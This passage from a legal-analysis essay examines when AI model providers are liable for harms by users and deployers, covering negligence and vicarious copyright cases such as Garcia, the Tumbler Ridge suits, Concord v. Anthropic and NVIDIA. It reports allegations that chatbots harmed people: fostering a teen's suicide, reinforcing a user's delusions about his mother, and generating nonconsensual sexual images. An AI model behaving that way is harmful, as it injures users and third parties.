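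Google asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the claims because it had neither made nor distributed the app. She allowed Garcia to proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design and that integration makes the product defective and causes the harm. Conway noted that Google would not count as a component supplier merely because Character Technologies used similar technology that Google had made public. But the complaint alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology, as well as computing services without which the app would not have existed.

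Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, and for this claim she did have to allege actual knowledge. Under the cases Conway applied, being careless or even reckless in not knowing is not enough. Conway thought the internal warnings made it plausible that Google actually knew the product was defective. She distinguished *Taamneh*, in which Twitter and others had served ISIS as they served everyone else, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that Google might have shown later that it or Character Technologies had dealt with the employees' concerns. Google denied having designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

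Garcia first argued that the defendants had a special relationship with Sewell because they controlled the app. Conway found no authority for this, since the Florida cases concerned institutions, such as hospitals, that had a person in their custody. She instead found a duty because the defendants had released something that created a foreseeable risk and were "in a position to control" that risk. On this reasoning, a company that controls its model may owe a duty of care even if it has no control over the people who use it.

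The judge in *Garcia* treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. In January 2026, Ramakrishnan notes, Character.AI and Google were reported to have agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true. Google's alleged role was also much larger than that of a company selling standard access to thousands of deployers, and the person who died was the user, not the victim of a user's crime.

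### Suits over what users did to other people

Several suits against AI companies concern violence or abuse by users, and they differ greatly in what the company allegedly knew. The most specific allegations of knowledge are in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT killed eight people. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm for the plaintiffs, says OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". A safety team allegedly found the threat credible and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders allegedly refused and closed the account instead. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

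In December OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss these suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued it did not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier apologised for not alerting the police.

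If the allegations are true, OpenAI cannot say that it knew nothing, but knowledge alone does not settle whether it had a duty, since someone who overhears a robbery plan generally has no duty to act. To get around this general rule, the plaintiffs can ask the court to recognise a new special relationship or argue that ChatGPT itself increased the danger. The second argument would not depend on the decision about the police, and plaintiffs could also use it in cases where the company had noticed nothing.

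OpenAI makes a stronger claim of ignorance in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, says ChatGPT should have recognised the danger and challenged his delusions about her. The estate describes Adams as "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT" (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). It alleges a fault in how the model behaved, so it does not need to show that any employee had read the conversations. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a related suit, but the ruling concerned overlapping court proceedings, not duty (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death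 suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

In another case, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it first learned of the situation on 8 April 2026, the day before she sued, and suspended his account that day. Her lawyer accused the company of refusing to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered the account to stay blocked. The judge granted her this protection without deciding whether OpenAI had been careless.

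xAI faces a proposed class action from people whom its chatbot Grok depicted in sexualised images without their consent. A user had asked for the picture of the lead plaintiff, who claims design defects and negligence, among other wrongs (Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). Her complaint alleges that xAI "knew or should have known" that people were using Grok in this way, according to Top Class Actions (2026). This is knowledge of a pattern rather than of a person. For a negligence claim that may be enough, whereas *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* show how little it helps a plaintiff who alleges aiding and abetting.

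### Applying negligence to the fraudulent letters

The people who received the bank letters lost money but suffered no physical injury, so the usual rule against recovering purely financial losses would probably defeat their claim at the first step. Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty of care to cover AI agents whose actions would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a person performed them. This might help the victims if the swindler told the model he wanted to cheat people, since a human ghostwriter who knowingly helped him would be an accomplice. It would help less if he had deceived the model too.

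If a court accepted the duty, the victims would have to prove breach by identifying something the provider should have done, such as training the model to refuse to write letters in a bank's name without evidence of authority, or checking for accounts that produce such letters in bulk. Common practice among providers would be useful evidence. In discussing suicide, Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer could be liable for not installing readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress, and the victims could argue the same about signs of fraud. The provider would reply that banks often write to their customers, and that a single letter looks the same whether a bank or a fraudster requested it. It could also say that it reasonably relied on the deployer to check who the users were.

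The victims would then have to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented their loss. If the swindler would have written the letters himself or used a rival's model, the provider's carelessness made no difference. Evidence on this point can come from the user. According to OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote that she would use another AI model because she disliked ChatGPT's newer versions, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. The victims would have a stronger case if they could show that the model let one man send thousands of convincing letters in a language he could barely write.

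The provider might also argue that the swindler's crime, not its own carelessness, was the legal cause of the loss. Courts once accepted this argument more readily. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a third person's crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A filter against fake bank letters exists to stop fraud, so a provider that carelessly left it out would struggle to argue that the fraud was unforeseeable.

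A warning from the bank would matter much more in negligence than the notices did in *Cox*. If the provider received the swindler's name and kept serving him, that would be the victims' best evidence of breach, though they would still have to overcome the rule on financial loss. With open weights, a warning after release would be of little use, and the victims would have to show that releasing the model was careless when the provider knew only that some downloaders would be dishonest.

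## Whether model providers control deployers and profit from their wrongs

To win a vicarious liability claim over the lyrics, the song's publisher must prove both control and a direct financial benefit. Judges have applied these two elements to search engines, payment networks and AI companies, and have often required more than Kaufman did in *Green*. The outcome can depend on how a provider supplies its model and charges for it.

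### Power to stop an infringement

Perfect 10 published photographs of nude models, and other websites copied them without permission. The company sued several large businesses that dealt with those websites. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided two of the cases in 2007.

*Perfect 10 v. Amazon* mostly concerned Google, whose image search led people to infringing sites. Google also placed advertisements on some of those sites and shared the revenue with them, under a contract that let it drop any site that infringed. The court thought Perfect 10 would probably fail to prove control, because a site that lost its advertisements could go on displaying the pictures, and Google's software could not compare every image on the web with every copyrighted photograph. *Rearden, LLC v. Walt Disney Pictures* (Koh, 2025) restated the rule that control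 requires both a legal right to stop or limit the infringement and the practical ability to do so.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Perfect 10 v. Visa International* (2007), the defendants processed card payments to the infringing sites for a fee, and they admitted receiving some of Perfect 10's notices about the sites. They could refuse the payments but could not block access to the pictures. According to EFF's *Perfect 10 v. Visa International*, the court held that a defendant must be able to control the infringement, "not just affect it". Judge Kozinski argued in a dissent quoted by the National Law Review that buyers received the images only after the card companies approved the sale, so payment was "an essential step in the infringement process". His argument has some force for sites that could hardly survive without card payments, but the majority's distinction is workable, because making an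 infringement unprofitable is different from preventing it.

A provider that hosts its model has more power than Google or Visa had. If it blocks the request for lyrics, the model produces none. The user can try a rival's model, but Napster's users could also go elsewhere, and that did not help Napster's defense.

The user in the example got the tool to produce the lyrics and then posted them on a website. The provider could have prevented the tool from producing the lyrics, but it has no power over the website. Closing the user's account would leave the lyrics online, much as ending Google's advertising contract would have left the pictures online. The publisher should therefore base its vicarious claim on the copy that the tool generated. But the more the publisher stresses that the provider's servers produced that copy, the more it seems to be describing direct infringement by the provider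 itself.

A provider might also argue that it cannot stop an infringement it cannot recognise. Disney made a similar argument in *Rearden*. Disney hired a visual effects company, Digital Domain 3.0, for its 2017 film *Beauty and the Beast*, and the company recorded the actors' faces with software called MOVA. Digital Domain had no right to use the software, but a court did not settle who owned it until nearly five months after the film's release.

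Rearden, the owner, sued Disney. Its contributory claim failed because it lacked evidence that Disney knew or should have known of the infringement. The vicarious claim went to trial, where the jury found Disney liable and awarded $250,638 in damages. Judge Jon Tigar then set the verdict aside, reasoning that Disney had no practical ability to tell whether its contractors were infringing.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the trial judge in September 2025. Disney's contract entitled it to weekly progress reports, let it review the work and ask for changes, and allowed it to end the contract over copyright infringement. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Cautionary Note for Studios in the AI Age* stresses that two Disney representatives took part in every MOVA session. The court said that whether control was practical was a "quintessential jury question" and held that Disney could be liable without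 actual knowledge of the infringement. It thought Disney could have protected itself by making enquiries, buying insurance or getting a promise of indemnity, and Disney did have such a promise.

*Rearden* is probably the publisher's best recent precedent, because Disney defeated the claim that required knowledge and lost the one that did not. But Disney had hired Digital Domain to make part of its own film and had representatives present during the work, whereas a provider neither commissions the deployer's work nor watches it. Koh also conceded that earlier cases gave some support to Disney's view that a defendant must be able to identify an infringement to control it. The provider could still rely on those cases, though software that matches text against known lyrics is much easier to build than the image recognition Google would have needed in 2007.

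### "Something more"

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act contains a similar phrase, which courts read more strictly. One of its safe harbours protects companies that store users' material, such as video sites, from damages for what those users upload. A company loses this protection if it has "the right and ability to control" the infringing activity and receives a financial benefit directly attributable to it.

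A company must delete infringing videos on request to qualify for the safe harbour, so counting the power to delete as control would undermine the safe harbour. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, therefore held that control under the statute requires "something more" than the ability to remove or block material. The Ninth Circuit later adopted the same reading.

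The cases give some idea of how much control is enough. In *Perfect 10 v. Cybernet Ventures* (2002), a company that verified ages for pornographic websites gave the sites detailed instructions on their layout, appearance and content. In *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013), the operator of several file-sharing sites encouraged infringement and personally helped users find infringing files. By contrast, the Second Circuit held in 2025 that it was not enough for Vimeo to promote videos its staff liked and discourage certain kinds of content.

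A provider would have difficulty using this rule to argue that a power to refuse requests and close accounts is never enough to establish control. The courts were interpreting a statutory exception, and they accepted that the words require more there than in ordinary vicarious liability. It is also doubtful that the safe harbour covers a model's answers, since it protects material stored "at the direction of a user", and a user who asks for lyrics has not uploaded them.

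Even if a court required something more, the provider might meet the requirement. YouTube had no part in composing the videos on its site, whereas a model provider trains the model, decides what it should refuse and may add its own instructions to every request. These choices considerably influence the wording of each answer, although the provider is influencing the model rather than the user, who still decides what to ask for.

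### Control in different forms of supply

The legal right to control a customer usually comes from a contract. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers of general-purpose models and counted 127 distinct restrictions on how customers could use them. He also found that the policies were difficult to enforce and that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced them. Companies have since rewritten many of these policies, so the count is out of date. But a clause forbidding infringement still helps the publisher prove that the provider had a right to intervene.

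Practical ability depends on where the model runs. The table compares typical arrangements, though individual contracts vary.

| Form of supply | Who can see the prompts | Who can filter or cut off use | Contract rights the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own app | The provider | The provider, down to a single user | Terms with each user |
| Hosted access | The provider's servers and the deployer | The provider can refuse a request or suspend the deployer; the deployer can remove a user | A usage policy that binds the deployer, which must usually apply it to its users |
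| Resale through a cloud company | The cloud company's servers and the deployer; often not the provider | The cloud company and the deployer; the provider mostly through them | Rights against the cloud company, and sometimes a licence with the deployer |
| Customer fine-tuning on the provider's servers | The provider's servers and the deployer, including the training examples | The provider can screen the examples and withdraw the altered model | The usage policy and any special terms for fine-tuning |
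| Open weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Licence terms, which the provider must enforce by legal action |

A provider has the firmest control when people use its own app, because it deals with them directly. "Seeing" a prompt generally means that software processes it, and the provider may not keep it for long. In 2025, for example, OpenAI ordinarily kept what business customers sent through its API for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and exempted some approved customers from this retention. A short retention period makes complaints harder to investigate, but a filter can still work while the model is answering.

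A provider is less able to supervise the use of its model when a cloud company resells it. Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models, stated that the model developers had no access to customers' prompts or outputs. The publisher could still cite *Netcom* on indirect control, but Netcom could delete particular postings itself. A provider that cannot see prompts would have to persuade a large cloud company to find and remove a user whom neither of them can name. The cloud company might be the more natural defendant because it runs the servers.

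Fine-tuning can increase the provider's control over the deployer. Suppose the deployer uploads ten thousand song lyrics and asks the provider to train the model further on them. A file full of lyrics is much easier to notice than one request among millions, and the provider can decline to train on it. The provider loses that control if the deployer takes the altered model and runs it elsewhere.

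With open weights, the provider may have a legal right to control how deployers use the model but no practical ability to do so. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models (2024) required users to follow an acceptable use policy, and allowed Meta to terminate the licence of anyone who broke it. The user then had to delete the model, but the model would keep working if they did not. Meta would have to find out who had broken the terms and take them to court, which is a remedy after the breach and does not let Meta supervise how the model is used.

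A company can supply a model in several ways. In *Advance Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (McMahon, 2025), the judge described how customers of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, could pay to use its models through Cohere's own interface or negotiate an agreement to run them on other infrastructure. A finding that Cohere controlled what users did through its interface would not automatically extend to customers who ran the models elsewhere. Plaintiffs who speak of a provider's control over "its model" can easily miss this distinction.

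### What the NVIDIA and Alphabet rulings say about control

Judge Tigar issued the clearest ruling on control over an AI company's customers nearly eight months after the Ninth Circuit reversed him in *Rearden*. NVIDIA offers a software toolkit for building language models. A group of authors alleged that the toolkit included scripts, or small automated programs, that downloaded a dataset called The Pile and prepared it for training, and that The Pile contained pirated copies of their books. They argued that NVIDIA was secondarily liable for what customers did with the scripts.

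Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim on 5 May 2026 but let the authors amend it. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* reports that the authors had shown only that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, and had not alleged that it had a legal right or practical ability to stop customers from obtaining or using the books. Tigar contrasted the case with one in which the defendant kept central control and could block users' access.

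The contributory infringement claim survived. The authors alleged that NVIDIA had trained models on The Pile, then wrote and distributed scripts that customers could use to get the same dataset. Tigar thought this supported both inducement and a service tailored to infringement, because the scripts allegedly served only to speed up infringement. As Frankfurt Kurnit points out, NVIDIA wanted him to consider the whole toolkit, which has many lawful uses, but the authors had based their claim on the scripts.

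The NVIDIA ruling shows that the vicarious claim can be the harder one to bring, although lawyers often treat it as the easier one because it does not require a guilty state of mind. NVIDIA's alleged conduct was more blameworthy than that of a provider that knew nothing, yet NVIDIA did not have to answer the vicarious claim, at least as the authors had pleaded it. A provider of open weights could rely on the ruling almost directly. The ruling helps a provider of hosted access much less, because that provider can refuse requests, which is the kind of central control that Tigar found missing.

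Authors and visual artists sued Google for using their works to train models such as Gemini. They claimed that its parent company, Alphabet, was vicariously liable because it had "control authority" over Google and could have made it comply with copyright law. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, reports that the federal court in northern California dismissed the claim against Alphabet with prejudice, so the plaintiffs could not refile it. Shared executives and a role in setting strategy were not enough, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that Alphabet helped choose the datasets or had the technical ability to detect and stop the copying.

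This claim was about training, not misuse by a customer, but it matters for providers because the court insisted on facts about the particular infringement. If a parent company does not control everything its subsidiary does, a supplier can hardly control everything its customers do just because it could end their contracts. The publisher would need to describe the provider's filters, logs and refusals, and explain how they could have stopped this copy.

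### When a fee counts as a direct benefit

Even if the publisher proves control, it must still connect the provider's income to the infringement. Courts usually ask whether the infringing material was a "draw" for customers, as the cheap counterfeits were at Cherry Auction's flea market.

The writer Harlan Ellison sued AOL because its servers carried copies of his stories that someone had posted to an online discussion group. In *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that the financial benefit test can be met even if infringing material is a small part of what attracts customers, so long as it causes some financial gain. But Ellison lost on this point because he had no evidence that AOL gained subscribers through the infringing postings or lost any when it blocked them. *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017) made the test stricter by requiring a link between the financial gain and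 infringement of the plaintiff's own works. Showing that pirated material in general attracts customers is not enough.

The leading ruling on flat fees is the Fourth Circuit's 2024 decision in *Cox*, which came before the Supreme Court's. The Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious liability claim because subscribers paid Cox the same monthly fee for internet access whether or not they infringed.

Sony and the other music companies pointed out that Cox had kept repeat infringers as customers to keep their subscriptions. The court thought that money was payment for internet access, not a gain from the infringement itself. The companies also argued that people who shared files paid extra for faster connections, but the court saw no evidence that these customers wanted the speed to infringe, since games and lawful films also need it. Nothing suggested that anyone had chosen Cox over a competitor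 because it was lenient about infringement.

Now suppose the deployer of the writing tool pays the provider $60,000 a year for unlimited use, and one user asks for song lyrics a hundred times. The provider earns nothing extra, so under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning the publisher would have to show that the lyrics helped sell the licence. It could use, for example, an email in which the deployer says it chose this model because competing models refuse to reproduce songs. Without such evidence, the claim would probably fail.

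If the provider charges two cents a request instead, the same hundred requests bring in $2. That sum is trivial, but under *Ellison* the size of the gain does not matter, and the provider would not have earned the $2 without those requests. The publisher can therefore show that the provider gained from the infringement itself, which Sony could not show in its case. This puts the publisher closer to the position of the songs' owners in *Green*.

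A provider can reasonably reply that it sells computation at a uniform price and has no stake in whether the answer infringes. Many providers, including Cohere, charge by the length of the prompt and the output, so they earn something even from a refusal, though less than from reproducing a song's lyrics. *Visa* does not settle the point, because the Ninth Circuit decided the case on control and did not need to decide whether a fee on every payment was a direct financial interest.

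So far, one judge has accepted the argument from per-request charges in an AI case. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), eight music publishers sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over the lyrics of 500 songs. In March 2025, the Northern District of California dismissed their vicarious and contributory claims but let them amend. Even then, the court rejected Anthropic's argument that it had no direct financial interest in users' infringement, so the dismissal must have rested on something else.

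In October 2025 the court let the amended claim proceed. Anthropic contested only financial interest, repeating its earlier argument to preserve it for appeal. The publishers alleged that Anthropic received a payment each time an end user requested their lyrics through its API, and another each time the model produced them. They also alleged that "countless users" had asked for the lyrics, and that Claude would be less popular and valuable without the text, including lyrics, that Anthropic had trained it on. The court found these allegations sufficient.

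The payment argument seems stronger than the argument about popularity. Training on lyrics may make a model more valuable, but that benefit comes from the developer's own copying, and the vicarious liability claim requires a benefit from what users did. Someone might prefer a model trained on many songs because it writes better birthday verses, without ever asking it to reproduce a song.

*Concord* is also not a decision that Anthropic controls its users. Anthropic did not dispute control in that motion, so the court did not have to consider it. Anthropic also denied some of the publishers' allegations, including those about its guardrails (the filters meant to stop the model reproducing lyrics). The publishers alleged that Anthropic had learned of specific requests through the guardrails. The court relied on this allegation for the contributory claim, under the knowledge test that the Supreme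 Court rejected five months later, but the vicarious claim did not depend on it.

In the NVIDIA case, Tigar rejected the allegations of both control and financial benefit. The authors had alleged, without supporting facts, that access to The Pile attracted customers. Loeb & Loeb do not report any allegation that NVIDIA earned a fee each time someone ran the scripts. The ruling is compatible with the one in the music publishers' case, because the publishers could point to particular payments rather than only a general attraction for customers.

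A provider with more control over users can profit less directly from their infringement. A provider that sells monthly subscriptions to its own app has close control over users but earns nothing extra from an infringing request. One that charges deployers by usage has less control over the individual user but profits more directly from each request. A provider that gives open weights away has neither control nor direct profit. Providers could reduce their exposure to liability by moving customers to flat fees, which would be an odd result because the change would not prevent infringement.

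### Proof that real users infringed

All of this applies only if a user infringed, which can be difficult to prove outside the example because users type their requests in private. Copyright owners therefore tend to hire investigators to prompt the model and record what it produces. But someone who copies a work on the owner's behalf arguably has the owner's permission and so does not infringe.

Cohere relied on this problem when a group of news publishers, including Forbes, The Atlantic and the publisher of the *Toronto Star*, sued it for direct and secondary infringement. The publishers supplied 75 outputs that their investigators had obtained, and said that 50 included word-for-word copying. When one investigator asked about "the unknowability of the undecided voter", the model allegedly copied eight of ten paragraphs from a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes. Cohere replied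 that real customers did not use its product this way, and that the investigators had broken its terms of service to get the results.

McMahon refused to dismiss the secondary claims in November 2025. She accepted that infringement "typically takes place behind closed doors", and thought the examples gave reason to expect evidence of infringement by real users once the parties exchanged documents. Cohere promoted its models as a way to follow the news, and its free demonstration came with a pre-filled request to summarise recent technology news, which made it plausible that customers would ask similar questions. The alleged breach of the terms of service did not change her conclusion.

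The court said little about control or profit. Cohere challenged the vicarious liability theory only by arguing that the publishers had not alleged direct infringement by anyone else. Its other arguments concerned contributory infringement, and the Supreme Court has since changed the law on that subject.

Investigators' examples may carry less weight later in a case. McMahon distinguished the older *Matthew Bender v. West*, where, even after both sides had finished gathering evidence, West Publishing Company could point to no infringement by third parties except by its own lawyers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* argues that a trial court should ask whether ordinary use produces infringing outputs, or only skilled prompting that breaks the rules. It notes that the English judge in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* also gave more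 weight to evidence of real-world use. This seems right for a vicarious claim, because if only a determined investigator can get the lyrics out, the provider has probably earned very little from users who did so, and its filters may be about as good as anyone could expect.

A provider that did not know about the misuse may still hold the best evidence against itself. If it has kept its logs, they can show how often users asked for a song and what the model replied. The publisher in the example is unusually lucky, because the user put the lyrics on a public website. Most people who get a model to recite a song probably do nothing with it that an outsider could see.

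### Microsoft, OpenAI and the image generators

The many copyright cases against OpenAI in New York have not yet produced a ruling on vicarious liability for users' infringements. Some plaintiffs have not made the claim. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, considered a complaint by the publisher Ziff Davis that listed nine causes of action, including contributory but not vicarious infringement.

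The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* then removed much of the contributory case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the news publishers agreed to drop their claims that OpenAI had materially contributed to end users' infringement. Stein dismissed those claims with prejudice against OpenAI and Microsoft. He also refused to let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for amending so late. These rulings did not decide whether either company was vicariously liable.

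Book authors claim that Microsoft is vicariously liable for OpenAI's conduct, rather than for that of users. They say that OpenAI downloaded pirated books and trained its models on them while Microsoft was investing in the company and working with it. *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (Nelson, 2026), a brief from September 2026, asks Stein to hold Microsoft vicariously liable without a trial. The brief relies on agreements that the two companies signed in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and argues that a defendant must use its powers of control to the "fullest extent" to avoid liability. The public version redacts the contract terms that supposedly gave Microsoft those powers.

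The argument resembles the failed claim against Alphabet, with an investor in place of a parent company. It could still succeed if the hidden terms gave Microsoft a say over the data that OpenAI used, since the plaintiffs in the Alphabet case alleged nothing so specific. According to the brief, the authors' contributory claim against Microsoft depends on disputed facts and is not ready for the same treatment. The brief is one party's argument, and Microsoft may describe the agreements very differently. If the authors win on this point, the ruling would help the song's publisher only indirectly, because Microsoft's power over a business partner's training data differs from a provider's power over an unknown user's request.

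Film studios have brought claims closer to the example. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the companies behind Hailuo AI, which makes images and short videos, after it produced near-perfect likenesses of their characters. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the court allowed the secondary claim to proceed because the companies had used those characters in their advertising. This is an inducement theory, so the court did not need to decide whether the companies controlled their users.

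The suits against Midjourney may raise that question directly. In August 2026, the studios told the court that Midjourney's motion for judgment did not address their vicarious liability theory, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney runs its own image generator and has long sold it by subscription. The studios should therefore find control easier to prove than the authors suing NVIDIA did, but they may have to show that customers subscribe partly to make pictures of the studios' characters.

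## Whether liability without knowledge would make providers more careful

A provider facing vicarious liability might prevent more misuse, as supporters of the control test hope, or it might restructure its business so that it no longer had the control or the profit that the test requires. Its choice would depend largely on cost. Scholars of law and economics were studying this problem long before companies sold access to language models.

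### When to make someone else pay

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who were not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might have been able to prevent the wrong, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Landes and Lichtman (2003), in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, used economics to analyze secondary liability in copyright. Both then joined eight other scholars in supporting the film and music companies in *Grokster*. Arrow, Ayres and colleagues, in *Brief of Amici Curiae Kenneth J. Arrow*, drew on Kraakman and on work by Steven Shavell and Alan Sykes about accidents and vicarious liability.

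They argue first that if the wrongdoer is easy to find, cheap to sue and able to pay, the threat of a lawsuit against him is enough, and nobody else needs to be liable. Even if he is seldom caught, heavier penalties may make up for that. But a heavier penalty does little to deter someone with no money, and the swindler who sent the bank letters probably has none. The user who posted the lyrics may be easier to find, though suing him could cost the publisher more than it would recover.

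There are two reasons to make one party liable for a wrong committed by another. The first is that the liable party can prevent the wrong cheaply, as an employer can by screening and supervising its drivers. The second applies even if the liable party can prevent nothing. A retailer that has to pay for its delivery accidents will raise its delivery price to cover the harm, and so make fewer deliveries. A model provider could likewise charge more per request, which would end some uses that were barely worth the old price.

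Arrow and colleagues also describe cases in which they would not impose liability. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by watching calling patterns more closely, but this would intrude on customers' privacy and probably block some legitimate calls. If an airport paid for all the noise it caused, its neighbours would have less reason to build houses with thick windows. Similarly, people who expected an AI company to cover their losses might be slower to check a suspicious letter with their bank, though few people would count on winning a lawsuit.

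A provider of hosted access looks more like the employer for song lyrics, because it can easily check the model's output. With the bank letters, though, it looks more like the telephone company, because a filter strict enough to stop the swindler would also obstruct real banks.

The economists' main objection in *Grokster* was that if a product's lawful uses protect its maker completely, the maker has no reason to discourage infringement, even when it could do so at almost no cost. The objection applies equally to *Cox*, which protects a general-purpose service from contributory liability unless the supplier encourages infringement. Of the two forms of secondary liability in copyright, only vicarious liability still gives such a supplier a financial reason to look for unreported infringement.

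### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that misuse of the writing tool would cause expected harm of $1,000,000 a year, and that monitoring would cost the provider $300,000 a year and reduce the expected harm to $400,000. Monitoring is worthwhile because it prevents $600,000 of harm for half that amount. Assume also that the wrongdoers cannot pay, that nobody complains to the provider, and that victims recover whatever the rule allows.

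Under a knowledge rule, the provider pays only for misuse it knew about and failed to stop. Under a control rule, it pays for all the harm. Under negligence, if it does not monitor, it pays for the $600,000 of harm that monitoring would have prevented, and if it does monitor, it pays nothing.

| Rule | Provider's cost without monitoring | Provider's cost with monitoring | Cheaper choice | Loss left with victims |
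|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | $0 | $300,000 | No monitoring | $1,000,000 |
| Control | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | Monitoring | $0 |
| Negligence | $600,000 | $300,000 | Monitoring | $400,000 |

The control rule is better than the knowledge rule at getting the provider to monitor, but no better than negligence, because monitoring saves the provider $300,000 under both the control rule and negligence. Those two rules differ in who bears the remaining $400,000.

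This result assumes that courts can recognise carelessness. If victims could prove it only half the time, the provider would expect to pay $300,000 for not monitoring, which is the same as the cost of monitoring, so it would have no financial reason to monitor. The control rule does not require victims to prove carelessness, which is an advantage for people who cannot observe what an AI company does internally.

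The control rule also discourages the provider from offering the tool at all more than negligence does. If the tool handles 100 million requests a year, charging an extra 0.7 cents for each would cover the $700,000. But suppose customers would leave rather than pay more, and the provider earns $650,000 a year from hosted access before these costs. It would lose $50,000 a year under the control rule and make $350,000 under negligence. Withdrawing the tool would be right if the tool did little good, but wasteful if users got $500,000 of value from it beyond what they paid, as in Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits that the developer does not collect.

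### Giving up control

A provider that releases the model's weights can no longer stop anyone from misusing it, so it pays nothing under the control rule. It would be better off releasing them if it would lose less than $700,000 a year in profit, net of any gains from the release. The provider that earned $650,000 from hosted access would therefore release them. Unless deployers did their own monitoring, the expected harm would rise back to $1,000,000, and victims would recover nothing from the provider, leaving them no better off than under the knowledge rule.

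A provider earning $5 million from hosted access would keep hosting and pay the $700,000. Companies that earn little from access, or that give models away to promote something else they sell, would be most tempted to stop hosting. In copyright, a company that charges by the request might only need to switch to a flat fee to avoid liability.

File-sharing companies did something similar after *Napster*. As Ochoa recounts, Napster could not comply with the injunction against it and shut down. Its successors built software without a central index. Grokster's software kept the index on scattered computers called supernodes, and StreamCast's passed each search from one user's computer to the next, so a court could not stop the copying by ordering the companies to shut down their software.

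This is good evidence that companies will redesign a product to avoid liability, but it does not isolate the effect of the control test. Napster was probably liable on the contributory claim too, and a company without an index also knows less about what people are copying. Grokster and StreamCast wanted to attract Napster's former users, so their position was very different from that of a provider that knows nothing of the misuse. They also gave up less than a language model developer might, because a model can be expensive to train and its developer may depend on selling access to recover the money.

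One reply is to make the provider liable for a careless release. *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the Drupal software project, argues that a developer controls training and the decision to release, while the businesses that build products control what the model can access and do. If each answers for its own choices, the developer is still responsible for choosing to publish the weights. Suppose a court found the release in the example careless and made the provider pay for the $600,000 of harm that monitoring would have prevented. Combined with the control rule for hosted access, this would make release worthwhile only if the provider lost less than $100,000 in profit by releasing.

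In practice the threat would be weaker. The founder of Drupal supports open weights and would have governments block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier, and Ramakrishnan points out that outside researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work. A court would have to weigh such benefits before calling a release careless. Victims would also have to prove that the wrongdoer used this particular model, which is harder when no provider has logs of the requests. Ramakrishnan thinks this difficulty gives developers a reason to choose the riskier form of release under any liability rule. Under negligence, however, they must weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself unreasonable.

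### Reasons not to look

Under a knowledge rule, a provider that pays for monitoring can end up worse off, because it becomes responsible for any misuse it finds and fails to stop. *Cox* has reduced this problem in copyright, but it has not given providers a reason to act on what they find.

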